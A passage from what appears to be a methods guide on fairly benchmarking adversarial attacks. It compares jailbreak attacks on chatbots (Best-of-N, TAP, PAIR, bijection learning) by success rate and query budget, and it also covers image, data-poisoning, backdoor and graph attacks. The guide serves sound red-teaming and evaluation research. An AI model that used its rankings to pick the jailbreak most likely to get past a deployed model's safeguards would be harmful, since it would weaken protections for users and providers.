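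That result probably makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. The sample contained only responses that one automated judge had already labelled harmful, so it left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. For the same reason, the study could correct reported success rates for false successes but not for successes the judge missed. It did this by multiplying each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirmed.

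Huang and colleagues have published 330 hand-labelled responses, none of them obvious refusals, that a team could use for a first check of its judge. All came from one chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, so a judge that does well on them still needs testing on responses from the victims in the team's own experiment.

### False successes add up

Each extra try gives the attack another chance to succeed and the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues apply the repeated-attempt formula to a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. If an attack gets 50 tries per request and never succeeds, this judge will still count about 39.5% of the requests as successes, assuming its mistakes are independent. A judge that seems very accurate on single responses can therefore be useless for evaluating an attack with many tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in practice with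 Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in that study. The attack's reported success depended unusually heavily on the judge's false positives.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent their 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary level of randomness, it was 100% according to the refusal-phrase judge, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B. One author read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the successes were evidently real, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. But more than half of the 100% was probably false positives from the refusal-phrase judge.

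One possible remedy is to require repeated success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count an attack as successful only if all k verdicts are "harmful". This greatly changes the quantity being estimated. If each of ten verdicts independently has a 90% chance of being "harmful", at least one almost certainly will be, but all ten will be only 35% of the time. In their tests, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when the requirement rose from one verdict to ten, although the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

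The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its verdicts are, to zero. Its size therefore reflected the judge's inconsistency rather than the attacks' reliability. A temperature of zero is sensible for a judge, but the repeatable verdicts it produces can still be wrong.

### Counting tries and other costs

Giving both attacks the same number of tries removes one source of unfairness, but which attack wins may depend on that number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on chatbots, with the same limit on calls to the victim model for each. It counted every response as a call, even when several came back together, and stopped at the first success. On 200 requests to Llama-3.1-8B with a limit of five calls, TAP, an attack that uses another language model to search for a wording that works, succeeded 60.5%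 of the time, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. With a limit of 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded 96.0% of the time and TAP 91.5%.

Both rankings are valid, but for different attackers. An outsider whose account might be suspended after a few suspicious requests would do better with TAP, while someone with unlimited access might prefer Best-of-N. He and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate at every number of calls up to the limit, so readers can see where the ranking changes.

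How the attempts are arranged can also matter. In the original tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time on Vicuna, and DeepInception succeeded 32%. But the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, so it got up to 25 responses, while DeepInception got one. When both were allowed at most five responses, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%.

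This reversal could come from the smaller number of responses, the smaller number of starting points, or both. To get rewriting down to five responses, Nguyen and colleagues cut it from five searches to one, which also removed four of its five starting points. Five searches of one round each would have used the same number of responses and might have scored differently. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the setup, but not which of the two changes mattered more.

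Attacks may also call models other than the victim. ReNeLLM averaged only 3.9 victim calls per request across the five chatbots that He and colleagues tested, and it succeeded on 98.7% of requests. It achieved this by making many calls to a second model that rewrites the request before the victim sees it. PAIR called the victim more often and the second model much less. He and colleagues therefore report the two kinds of call separately, and consider one attack more efficient than another only if it makes no more calls of either kind and fewer of at least one.

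Another option is to count total computation. This matters most when one attack calculates its changes from the victim's weights and the other resends the same request. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), one step of optimising a request can take up to about 100 times as much computation as generating one more response of 256 tokens (word fragments). An attack that takes 250 such steps and gets one response may therefore use as much computation as one that collects 25,000 responses. A limit on victim responses would heavily favour the first attack, while a limit on computation would favour the second.

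He and colleagues object that outsiders can't measure the computation inside a commercial chatbot, and that a single total hides which resource an attacker would run out of first. That is a good reason to use calls as the main limit for attacks on commercial services. A developer testing its own model can call it freely but pays for the computer time, so computation is the more natural limit in that case. A team unsure who its readers are can record both.

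### Matching the size of the change

A fair comparison of attacks on images needs to limit both how much each attack may change the picture and how much work it may do. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) matched both limits across 20 white-box attacks that use gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Libraries of attack code often contain their own versions of the same attack, so the comparison covered 102 implementations. It tested all of them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and a selection on four ImageNet classifiers.

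Each attack could use the classifier 2,000 times per image. Running an image through the classifier and calculating a gradient each counted as one use. Limiting the number of steps would have been less fair, because some attacks use the classifier twice per step and others restart several times or adjust their own settings. Cinà and colleagues put a counter around the classifier to enforce the limit without editing the attacks' code. After 2,000 uses, the counter returned only correct predictions and gradients of zero, so the attack could make no further progress. The benchmark then kept the best altered image found up to that point, which isn't always the last one.

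The size of the change was harder to match because the attacks have different aims. Some try to fool the classifier within a fixed limit, and others look for the smallest change that fools it. Cinà and colleagues turned the first kind into the second by running it ten times with different limits. They doubled the limit when the attack failed and halved it when it succeeded, until they had one limit that was too small and one that was large enough. Then they narrowed the gap between the two. All ten runs had to share the 2,000 uses of the classifier.

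This gives the smallest successful change for every image and every attack, which can be used to plot how the classifier's accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. A better attack lowers accuracy at smaller permitted changes. The curves for two attacks can cross, so the attack that wins at one limit, such as the popular 8/255 per pixel, may lose at another.

To rank the attacks, Cinà and colleagues reduce each curve to one number. They first build an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any of the real attacks found. If ρ is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ the size at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, and "area" the area under a curve up to ε₀, the score is

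$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\text{area}_{\text{best}}}$$

For a classifier with 90% accuracy and ε₀ = 10, ρε₀ is 9. If the best attack leaves an area of 3 and the attack being tested leaves 5, the score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 3), or 67%. An attack that always found the smallest known change would score 100%. No attack did, so even the leading ones missed smaller changes that another attack found.

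Implementations of the same attack differed widely. In one test on CIFAR-10, the original code for the APGD attack scored 90.9%, while the version in the popular library ART scored about 26%. ART's version restarted five times by default instead of once, so it reached its limit of 2,000 uses of the model before it could try smaller changes. The ordinary success rate would have hidden this problem, because with no limit on the size of the change, the two versions succeeded on 100% and 98.8% of images.

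However, the original code isn't always the safe choice. On ImageNet, it scored 36.2% and 39.1% under two ways of measuring the change, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97%. The two implementations used different formulas for measuring progress. To compare a new attack fairly with an older one, researchers should therefore try several implementations of the older attack and use the strongest.

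### Matching the tuning

AttackBench ran nearly every attack with its default settings. This treats the attacks alike, but defaults chosen for a longer run may work badly under a limit of 2,000 uses, as APGD's five restarts did. The ranking therefore reflects how well the attacks perform with their default settings. Measuring how good each attack can be would require tuning all of them with equal effort.

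Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how much an attack's settings can matter. They tested two attacks on 100 requests. They ran PAIR with nine combinations of settings (three instruction templates, each with one to three rounds of revision) and bijection learning, which disguises a request in an invented code, with 36.

| Attack and victim | Best setting | Average setting | At least one setting |
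|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, a researcher who tried all 36 settings of bijection learning could report a success rate of 81%, while one who picked a setting at random would report 16% on average. If the first researcher had invented the attack and the second was using it as a baseline, their figures for the same attack would differ by 65 points.

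Maple and colleagues propose publishing the gap between the best and average settings as a share of the best. This share is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral-7B. The measure is a useful warning, but it depends on which settings the researchers include. Fifteen of the 36 settings scored zero on Mistral-7B, and leaving them out would have made the attack look much less sensitive to the choice of settings.

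Maple and colleagues also propose reporting the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds, shown in the last column. This share is 18 to 33 points higher than the success rate of the best single setting. They conclude that different settings work on different requests, and that a defender who studies only the best one will miss many weaknesses. That is a reasonable point about defence, but it doesn't show that variety produced the gain, because an attacker who uses 36 settings also gets at least 36 tries.

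With one round of revision, the three PAIR templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests to Mistral-7B, and at least one succeeded on 48%. If each template's successes were spread randomly across the requests, we would expect 49%. Running the best template three times might have done about as well, but the study didn't test this. The 48% figure should be compared with other results that allow multiple tries, not with a one-try rate.

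For A and B, the team could try 20 settings of each attack on validation items against surrogates and keep each attack's best setting for the test. Choosing the best of 20 on the test items themselves would inflate the result for the same reason as choosing the best of several surrogates. If an attack's inventors recommend a setting, it should be among the 20. The team should also give both attacks about the same computing time for tuning, since 20 trials each could give a slower attack much more.

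### Choices to write down before the first run

A team that makes these decisions after seeing some results will be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to favour its own attack. Recording the decisions in a dated file beforehand is safer. The table shows what such a file might contain for two kinds of victim.

| Choice | Citation network | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The victim assigns the paper to any wrong topic | The response gives a complete, usable answer |
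| Items that count | Papers the victim gets right without an attack | Requests that a reviewer has checked against a named policy |
| Tries | One altered graph per paper | At least one success in K tries, for every K up to 100 |
| Judge | Comparison of topic labels | A named model and version at temperature zero, with hand-labelled samples for each attack |
| Size of change | One to five changed citations, each reported separately | No limit on wording, but a maximum length |
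| Work allowed | Equal computing time on the surrogates | Calls to the victim and to other models, counted separately |
| Tuning | 20 settings per attack, on validation papers | 20 settings per attack, on separate requests |
| Baseline | Random changes of the same size | The plain request, repeated K times |
| Crashes and errors | A crash counts as a failure after one attempt at repair | Repeated calls count towards K, and a person reads any unclear verdict |

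The last row matters because Cinà and colleagues found programming errors that made some published attacks crash. The comparison is unfair if the team repairs its own attack but records a zero for the other.

The team should also save every response in the order it arrived, so that anyone can later recompute the success rate for fewer tries or with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers often can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards because they kept only the totals. The record is most useful if the attacks run all K tries, although this takes more compute. If an attack stops at its first success and a stricter judge later rejects that response, nobody can know whether the next try would have worked.

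## Drawing several data splits and using them for every attack

The dated file should also specify which data the attacks will be tested on. Researchers often write that they used a "fixed split", which can mean either a canonical split or shared splits. A canonical split is one division of a dataset into training, validation and test parts that a whole field reuses for years. Shared splits are several divisions that a team draws once, saves and uses for every attack in the comparison.

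Whether the team uses one canonical split or several shared splits, attack A can't get easier data than attack B. But a canonical split gives the result for only one draw, so nobody can tell whether B would have won on another. With five or ten shared splits, the team can see how much the gap between A and B changes from draw to draw. Shared splits are therefore the better choice. Ngo and colleagues include public splits among their criteria for a good evaluation of graph attacks.

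### Rankings that changed with the split

For years, researchers tested many new graph models only on the same splits of three citation networks. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) ran four models on these splits and on a second random split of the same size. The table shows the models' accuracy on two of the networks.

| Model | CORA, usual split | CORA, second split | PubMed, usual split | PubMed, second split |
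|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 77.9% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MoNet | 82.2% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 70.7% |
| GS-maxpool | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

The top-ranked model changed on both networks, and on PubMed the lowest-ranked model moved up to second. Shchur and colleagues then used 100 splits of each network, with 20 sets of starting weights per split. On CORA, GAT averaged 81.8% and GCN 81.5%, so the rank changes in the first experiment were mostly between models that were nearly equal. The finding is less dramatic as a result, but it still matters for comparing attacks because a new attack and the best older one are often nearly equal too.

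Language researchers had a similar problem. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) reran nine programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Each had been reported as the best on the same standard split. They reproduced the published results on that split, but could not reliably reproduce some of the rankings on random splits.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that the draw of the data usually caused more than twice as much variance as the starting weights. When they changed only the starting weights between runs, the average of 100 runs was at best about as precise as two complete repetitions of the experiment, each with new data, weights and tuning. Redrawing the data for each run instead made the average as precise as two to ten complete repetitions, depending on the task.

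*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) explains why retraining helps so little. Part of the error comes from which items happen to land in the test set. Every model trained on that split is tested on the same items, so averaging over more training runs can't remove this part of the error.

It takes several data splits to find out whether a small gap in scores is real. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), changing the held-out planning problems moved a model's score by 11.0 points, while retraining with the same problems held out moved it by 1.5. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) reports that differences on two networks were near zero and changed sign from split to split. On a third dataset, one model's lead never exceeded 0.67 points but held on all ten splits.

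### When the training run matters more

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary accuracy, but a model's vulnerability may depend much more on the training run. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. For each of 100 images, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change up to a given size could alter the network's answer. Across the networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images with a proof had a standard deviation of 28.9 points at one size of change.

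This figure is the most extreme in the study, and on photographs of Mars the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. A missing proof doesn't mean an attack would succeed, because the verifier stopped after five minutes. Le and Cao didn't vary the training data, so their results don't show whether the seed matters more than the split. But networks with almost identical accuracy can differ a lot in how well they resist small changes, so a team comparing attacks needs several training runs as well as several splits.

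Language models can also vary considerably between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds caused about twice as much variation as the choice of 1,000 test items.

A few runs may also miss rare failures. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and found that the results often didn't follow a bell curve. Some models usually did well but occasionally did very badly. Shchur and colleagues saw such failures with GAT, whose accuracy on one shopping network fell below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 19% with three runs and 66% with 15.

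Failures like these can decide a comparison. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won on most individual splits but sometimes failed to learn, which left BERT with a slightly higher average. A single split put BERT ahead only 24% of the time, and a larger test set didn't help. Averaging over 20 splits put BERT ahead 56% of the time, still only slightly better than chance.

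### The case for one canonical test set

A canonical split saves compute, because each model needs training only once. It also lets researchers compare a new result with published ones without rerunning anything. Rankings on a canonical test set can hold on new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the steps used to build the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed, which suggests that years of reusing the same test images had not made the rankings unreliable.

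Recht and colleagues' results are good evidence that a standard test set can separate models whose accuracies are far apart. Accuracy on the original ImageNet images ranged from 21% to 83%. The order was less stable where the gaps were small. The model ranked first on the original images led the fourth-ranked model by 0.4 points, but on the new images it dropped to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first. Recht and colleagues replaced only the test images, so their experiment can't show whether the rankings would hold with a new draw of the training data.

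Results on shared splits can be just as comparable if the team publishes the splits, since anyone with a new attack can then run it on them. A stronger objection is that ten splits require training at least ten victims, which is easy for a small citation network but may be impossible for a large image model. A team that can train only one victim can still use the canonical split, but should claim only that attack A beat attack B on that split.

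Published splits can also become the standard ones, and later researchers may then tune their attacks to do well on them. A simple safeguard is to repeat the final comparison on a few newly drawn splits.

### Are random splits too easy?

Another objection to random splits is that they make the test items too similar to the training items. In practice, a model is often used on data from a later year or another source, a change called distribution shift. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert et al., 2020) compared random splits with newly collected text on seven language tasks, and the random splits gave overly optimistic results on all of them. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new text from a similar source.

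Random splits can also produce the wrong ranking. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from a program that labels parts of speech, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text. They recommend collecting several independent test sets or, where that isn't possible, using deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones.

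Chemists often put all molecules with the same core structure on one side of the split. In *Graph Label Alignment* (2026), a graph model did worse on five of six molecular datasets with this kind of split than with a random one of the same size, though the study trained only one model per split.

A comparison of attacks depends mainly on their ranking, though a harder split may give a more realistic estimate of how well a model works. Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, ranked four models that divide words into meaningful parts, in 19 languages. They used random splits and adversarial ones, which make the test words as different as possible from the training words, then checked both rankings against words they had set aside. The rankings from random splits matched 91.5% of the time, and those from adversarial splits 90.3%. When the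 set-aside words were unusual, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%.

These differences are small and come from a single task in which one model was far ahead of the rest. They count against the idea that harder splits are automatically more reliable, but they don't show that random splits are better for ranking.

It is also hard to predict how much a biased split will lower accuracy. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) introduces a library of 31 splitting methods, and its adversarial splits lowered accuracy by up to 36.1 points. But on a set of film reviews, one method didn't lower accuracy at all, even though a classifier could tell the training sentences from the test sentences almost perfectly. The sentences differed mainly in length, which made little difference to the model being tested.

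For A and B, the team can use random splits for the main comparison and add one test with a realistic shift, such as training the victim on older papers and attacking newer ones. It should report the two results separately, because an attack that performs better only on newer papers has a different use from one that performs better on a random mix.

### Drawing the splits

The team should remove duplicates before drawing the splits. Items that are merely similar, such as several photographs of one person or rewordings of one request, can stay but should be on the same side of each split. Larson and Shah's library has functions for keeping groups and near-duplicates together.

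If the items are dated and the claim is about future items, each split should put earlier items in the training set and later ones in the test set. The team can still draw several splits by moving the cut-off date, for example from 2019 to 2020 and then to 2021.

Each split should normally contain the same share of every class. Eve and colleagues recommend this because it takes almost no effort, although it barely changed the results for three of the four image models they tested. In a graph, matching the classes isn't enough. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that one node may be linked mostly to nodes of its own class, while another with the same label is linked mostly to nodes of different classes. The team can check that each split contains a similar mix of both kinds of node.

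Next, the team divides the items by use. With 3,000 papers, one split might look like this:

| Part | Papers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Victim training | 300 | Training the victim |
| Victim validation | 300 | Choosing the victim's settings and when to stop training |
| Surrogate | 600 | Training and validating the attacker's models |
| Attack tuning | 600 | Choosing each attack's settings, on surrogates only |
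| Final test | 1,200 | Supplying the target items |

In a citation network, every model still takes the whole graph as input. The split determines only which papers' labels each model may train on and which papers the attacks may target.

With several splits, a paper in the final test set of one split may be in the attack-tuning set of another. If the team chooses one setting for attack A by looking at the tuning papers from all the splits, it will have used many of its own test papers. The team can avoid this by tuning each attack separately within every split. It takes less work to set aside 600 tuning papers at the start, tune each attack once, and draw all the splits from the other 2,400.

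If tuning is done only once, an unlucky choice of settings affects every split. But in experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 repetitions took 21 hours with tuning done once, compared with 1,070 hours with new tuning each time. They consider tuning once satisfactory as long as everything else varies, including the data.

The team should then check that the splits differ. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* had only five to ten problems of each type, and two of its three random seeds held out exactly the same ones, so it had only two distinct splits.

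The team saves the splits before running any attack and publishes them as lists of item numbers. Publishing only the random seed is riskier because another version of the software may shuffle the data differently.

### How many splits, runs and targets

A team with limited computing time has to choose between more splits, more training runs and more target items. A formula for the variance of the measured success rate helps with this choice. Let s be the standard deviation of an attack's true success rate from one split to another, and r the standard deviation from one training run to another on the same split. If p is the average success rate, then with K splits, R training runs per split and T fresh targets per run, the variance is

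$$\frac{s^2}{K}+\frac{r^2}{KR}+\frac{p(1-p)}{KRT}$$

Suppose that s is 0.05, r is 0.03 and p(1 − p) is 0.24, which corresponds to a success rate of 40% or 60%. With five splits, three runs and 50 targets, the three terms are 0.0005, 0.00006 and 0.00032. Their sum is 0.00088, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. The table compares this design with some alternatives.

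| Design | Victims to train | Targets in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 splits, 3 runs, 50 targets | 15 | 750 | 3.0 points |
| Twice the targets | 15 | 1,500 | 2.7 points |
| Twice the runs | 30 | 1,500 | 2.6 points |
| Twice the splits | 30 | 1,500 | 2.1 points |
| 15 splits, 1 run, 50 targets | 15 | 750 | 2.3 points |

Doubling the number of splits, K, helps most because K appears in all three terms. Extra targets shrink only the last term, so with five splits and three runs, even an unlimited number of targets would leave a standard error of 2.4 points.

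The last design makes the best use of resources because it uses as many victims and targets as the first but spreads them over 15 splits. But with one run per split, the team can't tell variation between splits from variation between runs. Training a second victim on a few of the splits would give a rough idea of how large each is.

The formula assumes that each run uses fresh targets. If all three runs on a split use the same 50 targets, and the attack tends to succeed or fail on the same ones each time, the extra runs add little information about targets. In the worst case, the last term is divided by KT instead of KRT, and the standard error of the first design rises from 3.0 to 3.9 points.

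These values of s and r are only examples, and a team should estimate its own from a small trial. If r were as large as the 0.289 that Le and Cao found for certified robustness, the first design would have a standard error of 8.0 points. Nearly all of that would come from the training runs, so extra runs would help almost as much as extra splits.

For attack A in the original example, with five splits, one victim per split and 100 targets per victim, the formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points if s is 0.05 and r is 0.03, compared with 2.2 points from the simple calculation.

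There is no ideal number of splits. Splits drawn from one dataset share many items, so each new split helps somewhat less than the formula implies. Five is a common choice, but in every setting that Eve and colleagues tested, results were still becoming more stable at five splits. With 20 splits, some of their results on medical images and reviews were as stable as those from a single split with a test set about 11 times larger. Five splits also give only a rough estimate of s, with a typical error of about 35%, compared with 24% for ten. Ten is a sensible target when training takes little compute.

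All these figures describe one attack at a time. If A and B each had a standard error of 3.0 points and the team tested them on separate splits, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.2 points, slightly more than the gap. A shared split that makes the victim easier to fool tends to raise both success rates, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

### When the team can't retrain the victim

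A team testing attacks on a commercial language model can't redraw the training data or retrain the model with a new seed. Bouthillier and colleagues note that only the test data can vary in such cases, so their analysis no longer applies. In the formula, the terms for splits and training runs disappear, leaving p(1 − p)/T for T independent requests. The error is smaller, but the result applies only to one version of one model.

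The team can still split the requests. With 600 requests, it might use 200 for development and keep 400 for the final test. At a success rate of 40%, the standard error on the final test would be about 2.4 points. The team should use only the development requests for every choice that depends on results, including the settings of both attacks and the instructions for the judge. Rewordings of the same request belong on the same side of the split, as with any other group.

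If a program does all the tuning, the team can draw several data splits and repeat the tuning on each to see how much the results depend on which requests were available for development. Repeated splits work less well when people write or adjust the attacks by hand, because they remember requests from earlier splits. In that case, the team should draw one split and have someone else withhold the test requests until the attacks are final.

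The company may also update the model during the experiment. The team should record the model version and date of every call, and alternate between A and B instead of running all of A's requests first. Otherwise, an update halfway through could make one attack look better than the other.

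## Training the victims and choosing the target items

After saving the splits, the team can train a victim on each one and choose the papers that attacks A and B will target. Many studies describe these steps in a sentence or two, but either step can change a success rate by far more than the four-point difference between A and B.

### Changing one part of the setup

For years it was hard to tell which poisoning attack on image classifiers worked best, because each paper trained its victims differently. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the original setups of four attacks, then changed one part at a time. All four attacks plant altered images in the training data so that the victim later misclassifies certain target images. They measured each success rate over about 100 trials with randomly drawn targets.

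| Setup | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden-Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Victim is a ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Common training recipe | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Smaller changes to the pictures | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on separate images | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

Feature Collision had the highest success rate in the original setups but the lowest on a ResNet-18, a widely used image network. Switching to a ResNet-18 did not lower Convex Polytope's success rate, but only because its original setup already used one.

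The "common training recipe" changes both the victim's optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and its training images, which are rescaled, randomly flipped and cropped. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the old optimiser and changed only the treatment of the images, Feature Collision succeeded 42% of the time and Convex Polytope 37%. The image changes therefore account for most of the fall in both attacks' success rates. Convex Polytope's success rate under the full recipe is 19.09% in the paper's main text and 12% in its appendix, but both figures are low.

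In the last row, a developer takes a network already trained on some images and trains it further on others. Three of the original papers used overlapping images for the two stages, which makes the victim less realistic.

The size of the training set also affected success rates. With 1% of the images poisoned, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26% as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, while Clean-Label Backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Results from two papers that both let the attacker poison 1% of the data may therefore not be comparable if their training sets differ in size.

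Schwarzschild and colleagues have weaker support for one of their criticisms, that success rates change dramatically when the class pairs are random. The original Feature Collision and Convex Polytope papers each tested mostly on one pair of classes, such as frogs and planes. Feature Collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs, while Convex Polytope succeeded 83% and 88% of the time. The five-point gap for Convex Polytope could easily be chance, and neither attack had a higher success rate on its original pair than on random pairs.

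The study ends with a benchmark that uses the same networks, training procedure and limit on image changes for every attack. It draws the target images at random using a published seed, so every attack gets the same ones. When the attacker knew the network and the victim's developer trained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, a newer attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time and no other attack exceeded 33%. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced that attack, cites an early version of the benchmark as independent support.

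No attack did best in every test. Against victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the Witches' Brew attack succeeded 26% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 2.3%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope did better, with a success rate of 44% against 32%. Each attack had only 25 trials on TinyImageNet, so the gap is 11 successes versus 8, and the reversal may be due to chance.

### The graph benchmark, step by step

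Ngo and colleagues apply similar controls to attacks on graphs. Their benchmark covers seven attacks, four ordinary victims and nine defended ones, and its procedure is a good model for testing A and B:

1. Draw five random splits of the network, each with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.
2. On each split, train the victim with every combination of settings on a list and keep the combination with the best validation accuracy. Tune the surrogate in the same way. Both use the unaltered graph.
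3. Train the victim three times with the chosen settings.
4. For each trained victim, pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly.
5. Attack one node at a time, changing between one and five edges, and restore the graph before moving on to the next.
6. For evasion, run the trained victim on the altered graph and check whether it now misclassifies the target node.
7. For poisoning, train a new victim on the altered graph with the same settings, and check its answer for the target node.
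8. Average the 750 outcomes for each attack and budget.

The second step, tuning, took 354,501 of the 453,461 experiments. GCN, a standard graph neural network, had 2,187 combinations of settings as a victim and 243 as a surrogate, although the text describes the two lists of settings as the same.

The printed pseudocode for the procedure contains an error. It records a 1 when the victim still gives the right answer and calls the average of these numbers the success rate, but the text defines success as a changed prediction. The published results fit the text, since the rates generally rise as the attacks are allowed more changes. Taken literally, the pseudocode would turn a success rate of 32.1% into 67.9% and rank the strongest attack last. The pseudocode for tuning has a similar error, because it passes the test nodes to the training function where the text specifies validation nodes.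 Anyone reimplementing the procedure should check the released code before copying either.

Ngo and colleagues choose the victim's settings on the clean graph and keep them when they retrain it on the poisoned graph. A real developer wouldn't know about the poisoning and would tune on the altered graph. Repeating the tuning for every target would take far too much computation, so the shortcut is sensible, but the results apply to a developer who chose the settings before the attack.

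The 50 targets are nodes that one trained victim classified correctly, but the poisoning result comes from a newly trained victim. Unless the program reuses the random seed, retraining will give some borderline nodes a different prediction even without an attack. Nettack's average success rate with one changed edge was 27.8% for evasion and 32.5% for poisoning across the three smaller citation networks, and retraining alone may account for some of the difference. The team can measure this effect by retraining on the unaltered graph and counting how many of the 50 targets the new victim gets wrong.

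### Rankings that depend on the graph and the victim

In citation networks, linked papers usually share a topic. The benchmark also includes two networks of Wikipedia pages, Squirrel and Chameleon, in which linked pages often belong to different classes. The table shows evasion success rates against GCN on the citation network Cora and on Squirrel when the attacker changes one edge.

| Attack | Cora | Squirrel |
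|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 69.9% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 47.7% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 13.3% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 52.0% |
| Naive baseline | 13.2% | 24.9% |

Nettack was second on Cora and last on Squirrel. Over all budgets and undefended victims, its average rank was 1.64 out of seven on the citation networks and 5.48 on the Wikipedia networks. FGA's average rank was better on the Wikipedia networks (1.92) than on the citation networks (3.10). A team that tests A and B only on citation networks should therefore limit its claim to those networks.

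Even that may be too broad. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, only three attacks finished within Ngo and colleagues' 120-hour limit. SGA, which ranked next to last on Cora, beat the other two at every budget.

PR-BCD's lead on Cora also depended on the victim. With two changed edges, it beat Nettack by 53.9% to 49.6% against GCN, but lost by 4.7 to 6.8 points against each of the other three undefended victims. Ngo and colleagues attribute PR-BCD's stronger performance against GCN to its surrogate also being a GCN. Nettack's surrogate was a GCN too, so this can't fully explain the difference. PR-BCD may fit its changes more closely to the surrogate, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

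The figures after "±" in the benchmark's tables are standard deviations across single training runs, not confidence intervals for the average. They also seem to be on two different scales. A summary table gives the naive baseline's result on Cora as 13.20 ± 0.04, and the full table gives 13.20 ± 4.33. The 0.04 is probably a fraction and the 4.33 a number of percentage points, since 4.33 points is 0.0433. The same summary table gives the standard deviations for defended victims in percentage points, so the undefended results look about a hundred times more precise than they should. In the tables of Schwarzschild and colleagues, "±" means one standard error.

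### Tuning the victim

According to Ngo and colleagues, none of the papers that introduced the other six attacks clearly reports tuning the victim separately on each split. Several of the papers used one fixed set of settings throughout. Four of the five researchers had also introduced GOttack, so the criticism covers their own earlier work.

To see whether tuning matters, they ran the attacks on victims with and without it. Tuning changed the success rate by 5.2 points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 16.4 points to a rise of 19.1. When SGA poisoned the data of a victim called GIN, tuning changed the result by an average of 15.3 points across the five budgets. Tuned victims were generally easier to attack on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder on a third, PubMed.

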